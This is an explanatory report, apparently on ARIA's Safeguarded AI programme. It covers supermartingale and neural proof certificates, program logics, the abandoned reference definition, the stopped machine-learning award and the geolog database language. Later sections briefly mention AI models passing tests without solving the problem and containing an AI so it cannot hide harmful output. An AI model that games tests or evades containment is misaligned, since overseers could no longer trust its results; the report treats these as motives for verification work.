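With only eleven levels, a computer could find the chance of an overflow by solving nine equations, one for each level from 1 to 9. But a system with six variables, each with 100 possible values, has 10¹² states, and a continuous system has infinitely many. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes two ways to handle such systems. Engineers can replace the system with a finite approximation, which tends to become very large, or look for a function of the state that proves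 the requirement directly. This function is a Lyapunov function when the requirement is stability, and it can be a supermartingale certificate when the requirement concerns overflow.

For the tank, let V(x) = 2^(x − 10). V equals 1 at overflow and halves with each level below that, so it is 1/128 at level 3. At any level from 1 to 9, its expected value one minute later is:

> (1/3) × V(x + 1) + (2/3) × V(x − 1) = (2/3) × V(x) + (1/3) × V(x) = V(x)

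A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. Here the two are equal, which the definition allows. The bound on overflow follows in four steps:

1. Imagine that the level stays at 10 once it gets there. This doesn't affect whether the tank overflows.
2. Average V over all possible histories. The average starts at 1/128, and no step changes it, so it is still 1/128 after any number of minutes.
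3. V is never negative, and it equals 1 in every history that has already overflowed. The average is therefore at least the probability of an overflow so far.
4. The probability of an overflow within *n* minutes is thus at most 1/128, however large *n* is. The probability of ever overflowing is the limit of these figures, so it is also at most 1/128, or about 0.0078.

The tank therefore meets the first requirement. The exact chance of an overflow is 7/1023, or about 0.0068. The bound is a little higher because V is 1/1024 at level 0, where the tank has drained and can no longer overflow. The function (2^x − 1)/1023 corrects this because it is 0 at level 0. It is 1 at level 10, its expected next value also equals its present one, and at level 3 it is 7/1023.

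V doesn't show that the tank ever empties, so the second requirement needs another function, for which we can use the level itself. Between 1 and 9, the level falls by an average of 1/3 per minute, and it cannot fall below 0, so draining from level 3 lasts at most nine minutes on average. The level therefore reaches 0 or 10 with probability one. Since it reaches 10 with a probability of at most 1/128, it reaches 0 first with a probability of at least 127/128, or about 0.992.

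The same certificates work when the chance of rain outpacing the drain is uncertain. If the level rises with probability *p*, the expected next value of V is (0.5 + 1.5*p*) times its current value, so V does not increase on average as long as *p* is at most 1/3. The proof uses only this step-by-step comparison, so *p* may change every minute, even in response to the level. A single certificate can therefore cover both random rain and uncertainty about its probability. If *p* could be 0.4, however, the factor would be 1.1 and the checker would reject V. This would be correct, because the true chance of an overflow would be about 0.042, which exceeds the villagers' limit.

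### Why finding a certificate is harder than checking one

The check above took one line of algebra, which would also work for a tank with a million levels. Finding V meant guessing that a function of the form r^x might work and then solving r/3 + 2/(3r) = 1. The solutions are r = 2 and r = 1, but r = 1 shows only that the probability is at most 1. There is no such recipe for finding V in a system with many variables and complicated equations.

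A valid certificate can also be too weak. The function x/10 passes every check for the tank, since it equals 1 at overflow and falls on average, but it only shows that the chance of an overflow from level 3 is at most 0.3. So when a search fails, the system may be unsafe, or the search may have missed a better function.

### Certificates for ω-regular properties

Mirco Giacobbe's project in Birmingham, with Diptarko Roy and Alessandro Abate, aims to provide such certificates for all of temporal logic. It builds on work that predates ARIA's grants. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) introduced the first supermartingale certificate for every kind of ω-regular property. The method translates the property into an automaton that runs alongside the system, and then into pairs of regions, A and B. A history satisfies a pair if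 it visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often.

To prove that this happens with probability one, they look for a function that is never negative and changes as follows:

- In A but outside B, it falls on average by at least some fixed amount.
- In B, it may rise on average, up to a fixed limit.
- Everywhere else, it does not rise on average.

If the system kept returning to A without ever returning to B, the function would have to keep falling on average, which is impossible for a quantity that cannot go below zero.

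In one example, a counter starts at 0 and effectively tosses a fair coin to decide whether to count up through the positive numbers or down through the odd negative ones. The requirement is that the counter is even infinitely often or, from some moment on, always negative. Neither condition has a probability above 1/2, so a method that proves one condition at a time fails. The new rule succeeds with a function that is 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even ones, where A is the set of numbers from 0 up and B is the set of even numbers. The function falls at every positive odd number, rises at even ones, and stays at 1 among the negative numbers.

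Abate and colleagues automate the search by fixing the general form of the function and leaving its coefficients open. The conditions must hold in infinitely many states, so a computer cannot check each one. For linear conditions, Farkas' lemma reduces the problem to a search for finitely many numbers. By this lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has a solution, another linear inequality follows from them exactly when it can be obtained by adding them up with non-negative weights and then, if necessary, loosening the result. For example, x ≤ 9 gives 2x ≤ 18 with a weight of 2. Z3 then searches for the coefficients and weights. It is an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a formula or proves that there are none.

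The draining tank can overflow, so it cannot meet a probability-one guarantee. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025), which ARIA supported, extends the method to probabilities below one. Its proofs have the same two parts as the proof for the villagers' second requirement. One function bounds the probability that the system leaves some region, using a rule that goes back to Harold Kushner's work in 1965. The other functions show that the property holds with probability one if the system stays inside that region.

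The lower bound the method proves depends on the choice of region. Suppose a gambler has $10 and bets $1 at a time, winning with probability 0.51. The chance of eventually losing everything is about 0.6703. If the region contains all sums below $50, the method proves a lower bound of about 0.62. If it contains all sums below $200, the bound is 0.6702. The 2025 paper proves that some region always brings the bound as close to the true probability as desired, for properties that do not depend on any finite initial part of the history. Running the automaton alongside the system turns every ω-regular property into one of this kind.

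The table gives a selection of results from the two papers.

| Year | System | Requirement | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Counter | Even infinitely often, or negative from some moment on | Holds with probability one | 0.09 s |
| 2024 | Heated room | Temperature eventually stays between 292 and 298 K | Controller found; holds with probability one | 4.11 s |
| 2024 | Heated room | Always below 310 K; if cold infinitely often, also hot infinitely often | Controller found; holds with probability one | 28.58 s |
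| 2025 | Gambler starting with $10 | Loses everything | Probability between 0.621 and 0.671 | 88.17 s |
| 2025 | Gambler starting with $50 | Reaches $100 before falling below $10 | Probability between 0.807 and 0.880 | 59.04 s |

These problems are small, since each requirement in the table concerns a single number, whereas a power grid has thousands. Tighter bounds also take longer to compute. For the gambler with $10, raising the polynomial's degree from 2 to 5 improved the lower bound from 0.380 to 0.621 but increased the time from 9 to 88 seconds. Extra information from an engineer can shorten the search for a controller. It took 4.64 seconds instead of 28.58 when the 2024 team supplied a safety mechanism that already kept the room below 310 K. A separate paper, *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025), also bounds the probabilities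 of ω-regular properties. It covers systems described by polynomials, with random noise of any distribution.

The 2024 rule cannot prove every true statement. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) describes a casino where a gambler starts with $1 and bets on a fair coin while solvent. Once in debt, the gambler can keep borrowing, but the coin becomes slightly unfavourable. With probability one, the gambler eventually falls into debt for good, but the expected number of bets before the first debt is infinite because the gambler occasionally stays solvent for an extremely long time. A function that fell by a fixed amount on each of those bets would need an infinite starting value, so the 2024 rule has no certificate for this casino.

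Abate and Ichtchenko's ARIA-supported paper closes this gap for systems whose states can be listed one after another, such as whole numbers of dollars. They split the problem into reaching certain regions and then having a positive chance of staying there. They prove that every ω-regular property that holds with probability one in these systems has a certificate of their new kind. For lower probabilities, there are certificates that come as close to the true probability as desired. This split also works for continuous quantities, such as an exact water level, but they obtained complete certificates only for states that can be listed. Proving that a certificate exists also doesn't provide a way to find it.

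### Letting a neural network propose the certificate

Abate's SAINT project in Oxford builds on work that uses neural networks in the search. In Abate's "neural proofs", a network is itself the certificate. It takes the state of the system as input and returns a number, as V does. Training and checking alternate:

1. A program collects sample states and trains the network until it satisfies the certificate's conditions at those samples.
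2. An SMT solver, using the full equations of the system, searches the whole range of states for a violation.
3. If the solver finds one, the program adds that state to the samples and trains the network again.
4. If the solver proves that there is no violation, the network is a valid certificate.

Suppose training on the draining tank produced the function (x/10)⁴. It passes at levels 5, 7 and 9, and would give a low bound of 0.0081 at level 3. But it fails at level 4, where its expected next value, 0.0262, is higher than its current value, 0.0256, so the solver can return level 4 as a counterexample. Nobody has to trust the training, because the solver checks whether the result is valid.

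*Fossil 2.0* (2023) presents a tool that runs this loop for a wide range of requirements and can design a controller at the same time. The tool consistently outperformed its predecessor, Fossil 1.0, but it did not yet handle systems with random behaviour, and scaling it to larger problems remained a goal.

According to ARIA, SAINT was also to connect exact solvers with statistical methods such as "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025), funded by a British research council rather than ARIA, describes one such statistical method. It trains a certificate on recorded histories of a system, without needing the system's equations, and then bounds the probability that the certificate fails on a new history from the same source. The bound depends on how few of the recorded histories would have been enough to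 produce the same certificate.

Such a guarantee is weaker than a proof, and it needs a lot of data when the permitted risk is small. Even for a certificate chosen in advance, showing with 95% confidence that it fails on at most one day in a million takes about 3 million recorded days without a failure, or about 8,200 years. Simulated days can be generated faster, but the guarantee then depends again on the simulator's accuracy. This statistical method therefore suits requirements like the villagers' 99% much better than their one-in-a-million limit on overflows.

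### Neural networks as tensors

The controller under test may be a neural network, in which case a proof has to account for the network's internal arithmetic. Stefano Gogioso's project aimed to speed up such calculations with methods from the simulation of quantum computers. A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions. Contracting two tensors means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, as in matrix multiplication, the simplest case.

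The order of contraction can greatly change how much computation is needed to reach the same answer. For example, multiplying three matrices of sizes 10 × 1,000, 1,000 × 10 and 10 × 1,000 takes 200,000 multiplications if the first two are combined first, but 20 million if the last two are. ARIA wanted algorithms that would find good orders for systems combining random change, software and neural networks. The weighted sums inside a neural network can be written directly as contractions, but the non-linear steps between them, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, cannot. That may be why the project also included automated reasoning, which can treat negative and non-negative numbers as separate cases.

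### Logics for software and its parts

Supermartingales suit systems that change state step by step. Other ARIA projects concern the programs, messages and machine-learning components inside such systems. Each project extends an existing family of logics or type systems, and the examples below use those families' basic rules.

In a **quantitative predicate logic**, a statement has a number as its value instead of true or false. For example, the value of "the level stays below the tank's rim" could be the remaining margin in centimetres. A "for all" statement then takes the smallest margin as its value, because it holds only if the worst case does. Machine learning usually minimises an average error instead. If a controller leaves margins of 5, 3 and −1 centimetres in three tests, the average is about 2.3 centimetres, even though the tank overflows in the third test. According to ARIA, Ekaterina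 Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey want one logic for both kinds of reasoning.

**Outcome Logic.** Traditional program logics describe what is true of every possible result, so "after the command, the valve is shut or stuck" is true even if the valve never sticks. Zilberstein's *Outcome Logic* (2024) presents a logic that can state that both results occur, and with what probabilities. If the valve is shut with probability 0.999 and stuck with probability 0.001, a programmer can analyse the next command separately for each case and recombine the results with the same weights. If that command sounds an alarm whenever the valve is stuck, the alarm sounds with probability 0.001.

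Alexandra Silva's project was to extend this logic to programs that make random choices while running side by side. *Probabilistic Concurrent Reasoning in Outcome Logic* (Zilberstein, Silva and Tassarotti, 2024) addresses independence, conditioning and invariants in such programs. When two programs share no data or random choices, a proof can multiply their probabilities, as the village's first certificate did for the pump and the valve. If both programs read the state of a shared fuse, they are no longer independent, so the proof has to consider the cases "fuse intact" and "fuse blown" first.

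**Probabilistic session types.** A session type describes one side of a conversation between programs. For example, a sensor that communicates with a controller might have the type "send a reading or a fault report, then wait for a command". The basic rule is duality, which requires the controller to have the mirror-image type, "receive a reading or a fault report, then send a command". If a programmer forgets to handle fault reports, the compiler rejects the controller before it runs. Nobuko Yoshida's team planned to add probabilities to these types and define their meaning using probabilistic Petri nets. The sensor's type could then state that at most one message in 100 is a fault report.

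A **graded modal type** is a type with a quantity attached, called a grade, such as a limit on running time. When a program performs one task after another, the type checker adds up their grades. If reading the sensor takes at most 3 milliseconds, a program that reads it twice and then calculates for 1 millisecond has a grade of 7. The checker would reject this program if the controller had to respond within 5 milliseconds. Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard want to apply this method to machine-learning programs that make random choices and treat functions as values.

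Ordinary Kripke semantics records whether a system can move from one state to another, and Alex Kavvos's two-dimensional Kripke semantics also records the evidence for each move. Suppose the valve can open because the controller ordered it or because a villager turned the handle. Kavvos's version can have a separate arrow from "shut" to "open" for each reason, while the ordinary version has only one arrow. Proving that something holds after every possible move requires a proof for each piece of evidence, and together these proofs can serve as a certificate. An auditor could then see that the argument covers the villager as well as the controller. States are also ordered by how much information they contain, so what someone has established remains true as they learn more.

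### No common format yet

These methods produce very different certificates. A supermartingale certificate consists of functions, a region, and a proof that certain inequalities hold. In a type system, the certificate is a record of how the rules apply to each part of a program, and in Outcome Logic it is a chain of statements about commands. Ammann's longer list includes case-by-case searches and the proof logs of SMT solvers. Two existing formats, Alethe and LFSC, hold such logs, but neither is a general format for the other kinds of proof.

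As of May 2026, a common format was still a goal. Ammann wanted the programme's software to store certificates next to the world models they concern, and to return counterexamples when a certificate fails.

Besides a shared file type, the checker needs a justification for accepting each kind of certificate as proof. For the tank, it can confirm that V does not rise on average, but concluding that the chance of an overflow is at most 1/128 requires a theorem about all supermartingales. Someone must either prove that theorem in a form the checker accepts or build it into the checker as an assumption. Neural certificates raise a similar issue because they rely on an SMT solver, which is a large and complicated program. Meeting Dalrymple's standard of a checker that people can verify by hand would require the solver to output a proof that a much smaller program can check.

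## What became of the plan for one reference definition?

ARIA planned for the 22 theory projects to lead to a single document defining the language, and for one Creator to deliver it by September 2026. By November 2025, a group of authors had taken over the job and was to base the document on one team's framework. As of 4 December 2026, the group did not seem to have published it.

### The second phase

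In its 2024 call, ARIA divided the theory track into two phases. In the first, teams would explore separate problems until September 2025. ARIA would meanwhile review their work, decide in March 2025 whether to fund a second phase, and choose one Creator as lead author of the reference definition. The second phase would run from September 2025 to September 2026 on an estimated £1.9 million, a little over half of what ARIA had offered for the first year. Existing teams would have to reapply, and ARIA would also invite new ones.

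Other parts of the programme depended on the document. The TA1.2 developers were to turn it into software, and the machine-learning area was to produce AI systems fluent in the language. ARIA expected a "cohesive solution" to emerge from the teams' different problems and approaches, but did not explain in its call how the lead author would choose between rival theories.

ARIA probably never held the open competition. On 18 November 2026, its programme page listed past calls, including a cancelled one, and the only theory call was from April 2024. Some existing teams continued into the second phase, since ARIA still marked 15 theory projects as active in August 2026, long after most of the original 12-month grants should have ended. ARIA does not seem to have publicly named a lead author.

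### Two meetings in 2025

Most of what is public about the authorship comes from the mathematician John Baez, a well-informed outsider. He chose not to join the programme, but some of its researchers are his former students. His methods for joining systems helped inspire Myers's framework, now called the double operadic theory of systems, or DOTS.

Fifty category theorists and software engineers from the programme met in Bristol in August 2025. In the discussion below his report on the event, *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, Baez (2025) wrote that DOTS seemed likely to play a big role. Matteo Capucci, one of the Creators, added that the category theorists were producing a toolkit for modelling and verifying systems piece by piece. He wrote that many of the ingredients already existed and that the new part was mostly "doing all of it at once". If so, the theorists' main contribution was integration,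 which they would have to demonstrate in the reference definition.

Three months later, about 60 people met in Edinburgh, and by then the plan for integration had changed. Baez described the change on the social network Mastodon on 19 November 2025, and more fully the next day on his blog, Azimuth, in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025). Under the earlier arrangement, Myers was to integrate the formalisms of many teams, which Baez called a huge job. Dalrymple had now separated all but a few teams from the main project and left them free to work on whatever they wanted. Three parts remained:

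- The "categorical core" is software for programming with concepts from category theory. Baez thought that Amar Hadzihasanovic, Owen Lynch and two others would build it.
- DOTS is the framework for joining models.
- The example applications include one by Jade Master on coloured Petri nets, whose tokens carry data, such as which pump is broken.

Myers, Sophie Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write a 300-page "thesis" by September 2026 on how the whole arrangement works. Baez's Mastodon post had named only Myers and Libkind. The plan still called for a long document by the same deadline, but the document would now explain one framework instead of merging many.

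Baez apologised for any errors and said he had not talked to enough of the people involved. ARIA has not confirmed that it separated any teams from the main project. If it did, those teams did not necessarily lose their grants, since most theory projects were still active nine months later. Baez was probably right about the thesis, because Dalrymple later gave a similar length and the same month for it.

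Dropping the merger made the job much more manageable. Twenty-two theories form 231 pairs, and anyone merging them directly might have to reconcile each pair. DOTS instead sets one standard that each formalism can meet separately. But the new plan leaves much of the work of connecting formalisms for later. A modeller who wants to connect two of them still has to translate them into a common theory, and somebody still has to settle the disagreements between the theories, such as whether an unknown can depend on earlier outcomes.

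The Creators on Baez's list who lead theory projects all lead category-theory projects, and none leads one on proof certificates or on combining chance with ignorance. The thesis may still cover both subjects well, since Lynch belongs to the Oxford team on probability and Baez said he had left out many names. But if the teams that specialise in these subjects are now free to do as they like, they have less reason to make their results fit the common framework.

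### The machine-learning award

ARIA announced another change on 28 November 2025. It had planned to give £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, to one non-profit organisation that would develop the machine-learning capabilities for the programme's workflow. It had offered up to five teams funding for three and a half months to prepare full proposals. ARIA called for those proposals in June 2025, with a deadline of 1 October.

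Dalrymple told ARIA's interviewer that the award ended after he mentioned to Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer, close to the deadline, that he would more likely than not select nobody. The technology officer suggested stopping immediately, which Dalrymple had not realised was possible. He agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved the decision in a call. The decision therefore probably dates from around the end of September, about two months before the announcement.

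The £18 million went to tooling, according to Ammann's May 2026 thesis. That is more than nine times the estimate for the second phase of theory, but she did not say how it would be split between theorists and work on software or human-AI interaction.

Dalrymple also widened the purpose of the tools, which had been to prove that controllers of physical systems are safe. He now wanted them to cover software and hardware verification, auditable systems of several AI agents, and "more informal knowledge". One reason he gave was that results come faster in information technology, which matters if AI is going to change society sooner than he had expected. The other was that people need better ways to oversee AI systems as those systems carry out longer research projects by themselves.

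His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which once used dedicated wires but now connect over the open internet. He also hoped that AI companies would use the toolkit to train their models. A model can sometimes pass tests without solving the problem, but a proof checker is much harder to cheat.

Together with the change that Baez had reported, this one meant that fewer theorists had to make the language cover more subjects. A firewall also tests little of what would make the language distinctive, because software runs in discrete steps and engineers can prove a great deal about a firewall without differential equations or credal sets. DARPA's HACMS programme had already verified software with the tools of a decade earlier.

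### ARIA's reasons

Dalrymple stopped the award mainly because AI was progressing so quickly. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and he pointed to measurements by METR, a non-profit that estimates the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. He concluded that many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to buy would soon arrive anyway. Later evidence also points to rapid progress. Ammann cited an experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself. Epoch AI estimated that this would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

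These results are about programming, but the machine-learning area had three technical jobs: helping people write world models, searching for proofs, and training controllers that can be certified. Progress in programming is most relevant to the first two because both involve writing formal text. A better general model may help researchers find a way to train certifiable controllers, but it does not provide one by itself.

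There was also a practical reason to stop, which Dalrymple did not mention in the interview. The award was meant to produce AI systems fluent in a language that nobody had yet defined. A team that started in late 2025 might have had to wait until September 2026 for the reference definition.

However, the decision left the programme dependent on models that ARIA doesn't control. The organisation receiving the £18 million would have had to meet high standards of governance and security. Ammann accepted that the value of AI agents still depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and listed as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A proof checker can reject these models' invalid proofs, but people still have to catch gaps in a world model, such as the tank's missing fuse.

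Ammann's second reason for changing the programme as a whole was that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. Dalrymple went further in *Alignment with Awakening*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview published on 12 July 2026. He cited a Reuters report from the end of 2025 about a Chinese effort to end the country's dependence on chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. He argued that the effort might fail but was credible enough to make a joint slowdown unworkable. The report came too late to explain why ARIA stopped the machine-learning award, though it may have influenced the changes of 2026.

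Dalrymple had not given up on the technology. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a contained AI system could still do useful work on problems with one provably best answer, because it would have no freedom to hide anything harmful in its output. He estimated that such problems account for 5% to 12% of GDP. The threshold in his 2024 argument for cooperation was 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that doubts about the size of the benefits were not what changed his mind. He thought companies and governments no longer saw the risk as high enough to stop racing.

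### The change of director

In 2026, ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, such as power grids, and made cybersecurity the main focus. ARIA said that AI progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The first-round projects were to continue until their scheduled end.

ARIA's notice of the handover from Dalrymple to Ammann is undated, but Dalrymple announced his departure in a thread on 1 April 2026. Ammann had been the programme's Technical Specialist since before it began. According to ARIA, she had effectively been running it alongside him, so the handover preserved some continuity.

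In her thesis that May, Ammann still promised "a reference definition", but she gave no lead author, length or deadline. The definition's contents largely matched what ARIA had asked for in 2024, from formal semantics to version control, but she also promised a library of theorems about joined systems. The tooling area was already fully funded, so a new team would need money from elsewhere to take part. If the thesis had appeared in September 2026, developers would have had about 15 months to build on it before the programme's planned end.

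The intended users had also changed. The original plan was to serve teams of people first and AI systems later, but the tools were now meant mainly for AI agents. In the July interview, Dalrymple said the tools would already have had to be ready to help prevent anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence. He now hoped that well-behaved AI systems would use them to prove things to one another and so cooperate against rogue ones. AI agents may cope with a reference that is too long and abstract for most engineers, but the people who audit the models will need something easier to read.

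### The document as of December 2026

In July 2026, Dalrymple said the thesis would be hundreds of pages long and come out in September. He described it as the theory needed to build large models that combine many types of mathematical modelling, each with its own literature. He thought the work was going well and expected useful tools at the end of 2027, in line with his original timeline, but he acknowledged there was nothing to try out yet.

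By 4 December 2026, the thesis was not on the preprint server arXiv, and a web search that day found no copy. The search did not include the website of Topos Research UK, where Myers works, and the authors may have circulated a draft inside the programme. A delay of a few months would not be unusual for a mathematical work of this length, so the missed date does not mean they have abandoned it.

The nearest public substitute is the May 2025 paper by Libkind and Myers, which Baez recommended as a source for some of the thesis's ideas. Capucci and Myers's April 2026 paper on stability contains theorems that would suit the promised library. *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations*, by Myers and a co-author (July 2026), gives category theorists another way to understand how a collection of systems depends on their interfaces and connections. That paper also refers to a book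 on systems theory that Myers wrote in 2023 but had still not published.

These papers provide much of the mathematics for joining models. None explains how to save models to a file or track their versions, which a programmer would need to know before implementing the language Ammann described. Meanwhile, developers have begun work on a language called geolog without a published reference definition to follow.

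## What is geolog, and how does it work?

Geolog combines a language for describing data and the rules they must obey with a database that stores the data and checks the rules. Several researchers in the ARIA programme are developing it. An engineer could use it to record which fuse protects which device in the village's waterworks, and to state that two devices on one fuse are not independent. The database could then reject the claim that the tank's safety proof relied on, that the devices were independent.

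### The prototype and the main project

Owen Lynch presented the project in a talk on 2 April 2026, *An introduction to the geolog project*. In the abstract, he promised "ambitious goals" and "controversial theses" but listed neither (Lynch, 2026). The notes of a developers' meeting on 21 April, which Obsidian Systems (2026) copied from the project's wiki, give more detail. Obsidian Systems, a software company, mentions multi-year work for ARIA on its web page *Rigorous engineering for the AI frontier*. Most participants appear in the notes only by first name, but they include Lynch and David Dalrymple. The participants wanted AI agents to propose proof steps and learn which rules they had broken. They also wondered whether geolog could beat Soufflé, an established engine for the rule language Datalog, on Soufflé's own benchmarks.

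Dalrymple had already made a prototype, geolog-zeta, which is on the programme's code server. Obsidian Systems published a fork (a separate copy) of it in February 2026. According to the README (Obsidian Systems, *Geolog*, 2026), the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that document and more or less the entire program. The prototype is mostly in Rust, while the main project has a different syntax and a compiler in Haskell, so a feature of one may not exist in the other.

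The name probably comes from Ramsdell's older program Chase, whose input language is also called Geolog. Obsidian Systems' *Projects Related to Geolog* makes that connection and traces the underlying idea to a 1994 paper in which Steven Vickers proposed geometric logic as a basis for specifications.

### Geometric logic

An axiom in geometric logic has the form "if A, then B", for all values of its variables. A and B can contain relations, equations, "and", "or" and "there exists", or can simply be "true" or "false". Three axioms for the waterworks might be:

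> protects(f, d) and protects(g, d) ⊢ f = g
>
> tank(t) ⊢ there exists a pump p such that feeds(p, t)
>
> independent(d, e) and protects(f, d) and protects(f, e) ⊢ false

The symbol ⊢ separates the "if" from the "then". The first axiom prevents any device from having two fuses, and the second requires every tank to have a pump. The third rules out independent devices on the same fuse by making that arrangement imply "false", which is how a modeller forbids something in geometric logic.

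A database can check such axioms with ordinary queries. For each axiom, Dalrymple's prototype finds the values that satisfy A and those that satisfy B, and checks that the first set lies inside the second. Database designers have long used rules like these. For example, the rule that no two customers share an account number has the same form as the first axiom. *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024) points out that people have used axioms with "there exists" to migrate and combine data, and have given them many names, including "regular logic" and "embedded dependencies".

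The logic also suits composition, because a geometric formula that holds in a small model still holds when the model becomes part of a larger one. If a series of pipes connects the spring to the tank, it still does after an engineer adds the electricity supply. "Every pipe from the tank has a valve" can become false, since the larger model might add a pipe without one. The axioms start with "for all", so they can fail in the same way. For example, if one model contains the claim that the pump and the valve are independent, and another contains their shared fuse, each model satisfies the third axiom, but the combined model breaks it.

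A and B cannot contain "not", "for all" or another "if-then". The rule "a drain is safe if none of its valves is faulty" therefore needs a detour through a second relation:

> drain(d) ⊢ safe(d) or unsafe(d)
>
> unsafe(d) ⊢ there exists a valve v such that on(v, d) and faulty(v)
>
> safe(d) and on(v, d) and faulty(v) ⊢ false

In a finished database, these axioms make a drain safe exactly when it has no faulty valve. A tool called Rusty Razor automatically converts any first-order logic statement into geometric form. The conversion can add relations and cases, which makes a model longer and harder to audit.

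Full geometric logic also allows "or" with infinitely many options (Chu, 2026, *Internal language of geometric categories*). For example, we can express the claim that adding 1 to itself eventually gives 0, as it does on a clock face, by writing "1 = 0, or 1 + 1 = 0, or 1 + 1 + 1 = 0", and so on. The prototype's syntax allows only finite lists of options.

Obsidian Systems describes the prototype as a type theory, but the mathematics for a full type theory based on geometric logic is unfinished. The *geometric type theory* entry on nLab, a mathematicians' wiki, calls the idea conjectural. In June 2026, Topos Institute's *Geometric Type Theory, Done Two Ways* outlined two possible designs, one of which draws heavily on an earlier type theory by Lynch. The first design leaves out function types, so a theory could describe one particular controller but could not treat the collection of all possible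 controllers as a type.

### The chase

Geolog can also use axioms to fill in missing facts. The chase is a procedure that looks for cases where the "if" part of an axiom holds but the "then" part does not. It adds whatever is missing and repeats until every axiom holds. Suppose pipes lead from a to b, from b to c and from c to d, and the only axiom is:

> leads(x, y) and leads(y, z) ⊢ leads(x, z)

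| Round | Known facts | New fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a leads to b, and b to c | a leads to c |
| 1 | b leads to c, and c to d | b leads to d |
| 2 | a leads to b, and b to d | a leads to d |
| 3 | All six facts | None |

The third round adds nothing, so the chase stops. Each round doubles the length of the connections the chase can find, so a chain of 1,000 pipes needs only ten rounds before the final check. But the database then contains 500,500 facts, so the main project's developers considered leaving such tables partly uncomputed and following the pipes only when somebody asks about two particular places.

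Axioms with "there exists" can keep the chase running forever. Suppose every pump must have a backup:

> pump(x) ⊢ there exists a pump y such that backs_up(y, x)

If the chase starts with one pump, it creates a second to back it up, then a third to back up the second, and never finishes. Two pumps that back each other up would satisfy the axiom, but the chase doesn't find this solution because it treats each new pump as distinct until an axiom equates it with another. The benefit is that any fact it derives about the original elements holds in every database that contains the starting facts and obeys the axioms.

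No general method can determine in advance whether the chase will stop. The prototype lets users limit the number of rounds, and a separate chase engine from Obsidian Systems limits the number of steps.

Equations can keep the chase from running forever in some cases. In category theory, every object has an identity arrow, and following an arrow f by an identity gives f again. Without the second rule, the chase could keep creating new arrows, such as "f, then the identity" and "f, then the identity twice". The prototype merges elements that an axiom equates, so all of these become f. Starting from two objects and one arrow between them, it adds only the two identities and finishes.

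Merging can also hide mistakes. If the database lists two fuses for one pump, the chase would apply the first waterworks axiom and merge them into one, even if somebody had typed the wrong number. The developers of the main project wanted modellers to choose which axioms the chase may use to add facts. A violation of any other axiom would produce an error.

### Theories, instances and a faulty proof

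A *theory* in geolog lists kinds of things, the functions and relations between them, and the axioms. An *instance* supplies the elements and facts, so a theory is roughly like the design of a database and an instance is like its contents. A theory can take an instance of another theory as a parameter. In the README's main example, the theory of token arrangements takes a Petri net as its parameter, because tokens need places to go.

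The net has three places, A, B and C. One event moves a token from A to B and another moves it back, while a third consumes one token from A and one from B to produce a token in C. The problem is to get a token to C, starting with two tokens in A. The solution is to move one token to B and then fire the third event.

In geolog, this solution is itself an instance. It lists the two events and a wire that carries the token from the first to the second. It also pairs the remaining inputs and outputs with the starting and final tokens. The axioms require every input of an event to have a source and every output to have a destination. The instance is a proof certificate because the database can check it without searching for a solution.

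However, the axioms in the README would also accept a false proof that a single token in A can produce a token in C:

1. The first event moves the token from A to B.
2. Two wires leave that event's output. One goes to the third event, and the other goes to the event that moves a token back to A.
3. A wire carries the returned token to the third event's remaining input.

Every input has a source and every output has a destination, so the instance passes. But it uses one token twice, and the third event really needs two tokens. This axiom would block the false proof:

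> source(w) = source(v) ⊢ w = v

Here source(w) is the output where wire w starts. The model would need further axioms to prevent an output from counting as both a final token and an input to another event, and to prevent events from supplying each other in a loop. Obsidian Systems' *Geolog Summary* (2026) reports that all 168 of the prototype's tests pass, but a test that only confirms correct solutions cannot reveal this kind of error, which, like the tank's missing fuse, is in the model rather than the checker.

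### Storage and version control

The prototype never erases data. When a user removes an element, the program records the removal with a mark called a tombstone. A commit saves the changes since the previous version. If the village replaces its pump, the next commit contains a tombstone for the old pump and the facts about the new one. Obsidian Systems' *Geolog Project Notes* (2026) presents keeping the earlier data as a way to maintain a complete audit trail.

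ARIA asked for version control from the start, but its other requirements for the software changed. In February 2025, ARIA offered £14.2 million for three to six teams across software infrastructure (TA1.2) and human-AI interaction (TA1.3). The infrastructure teams would first work out detailed requirements with the theorists, then build a professional-grade implementation of the theorists' language. ARIA also wanted strong encryption and checkers for several kinds of proof, including those from SMT solvers and Lean. It planned to review each project after 12 months.

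By May 2026, Ammann wanted software designed mainly for large numbers of AI agents working at once. She set out five requirements, which the table compares with the prototype and the plans from the April meeting.

| Requirement | Prototype, February–March 2026 | Main project's ideas, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured objects in place of text files | Stores typed elements and facts, but users write theories as text | Give other software direct access, starting with programs in TypeScript |
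| Branching and merging, with conflicts that name the broken rule | Has commits and a history, but no listed merge command | Allow merge commits that state which data they leave out |
| Writes that carry proofs, without rechecking the whole database | Checks axioms automatically, but has no described system for attaching proofs to writes | Store proofs as lists of rule applications and recheck only what a change affects |
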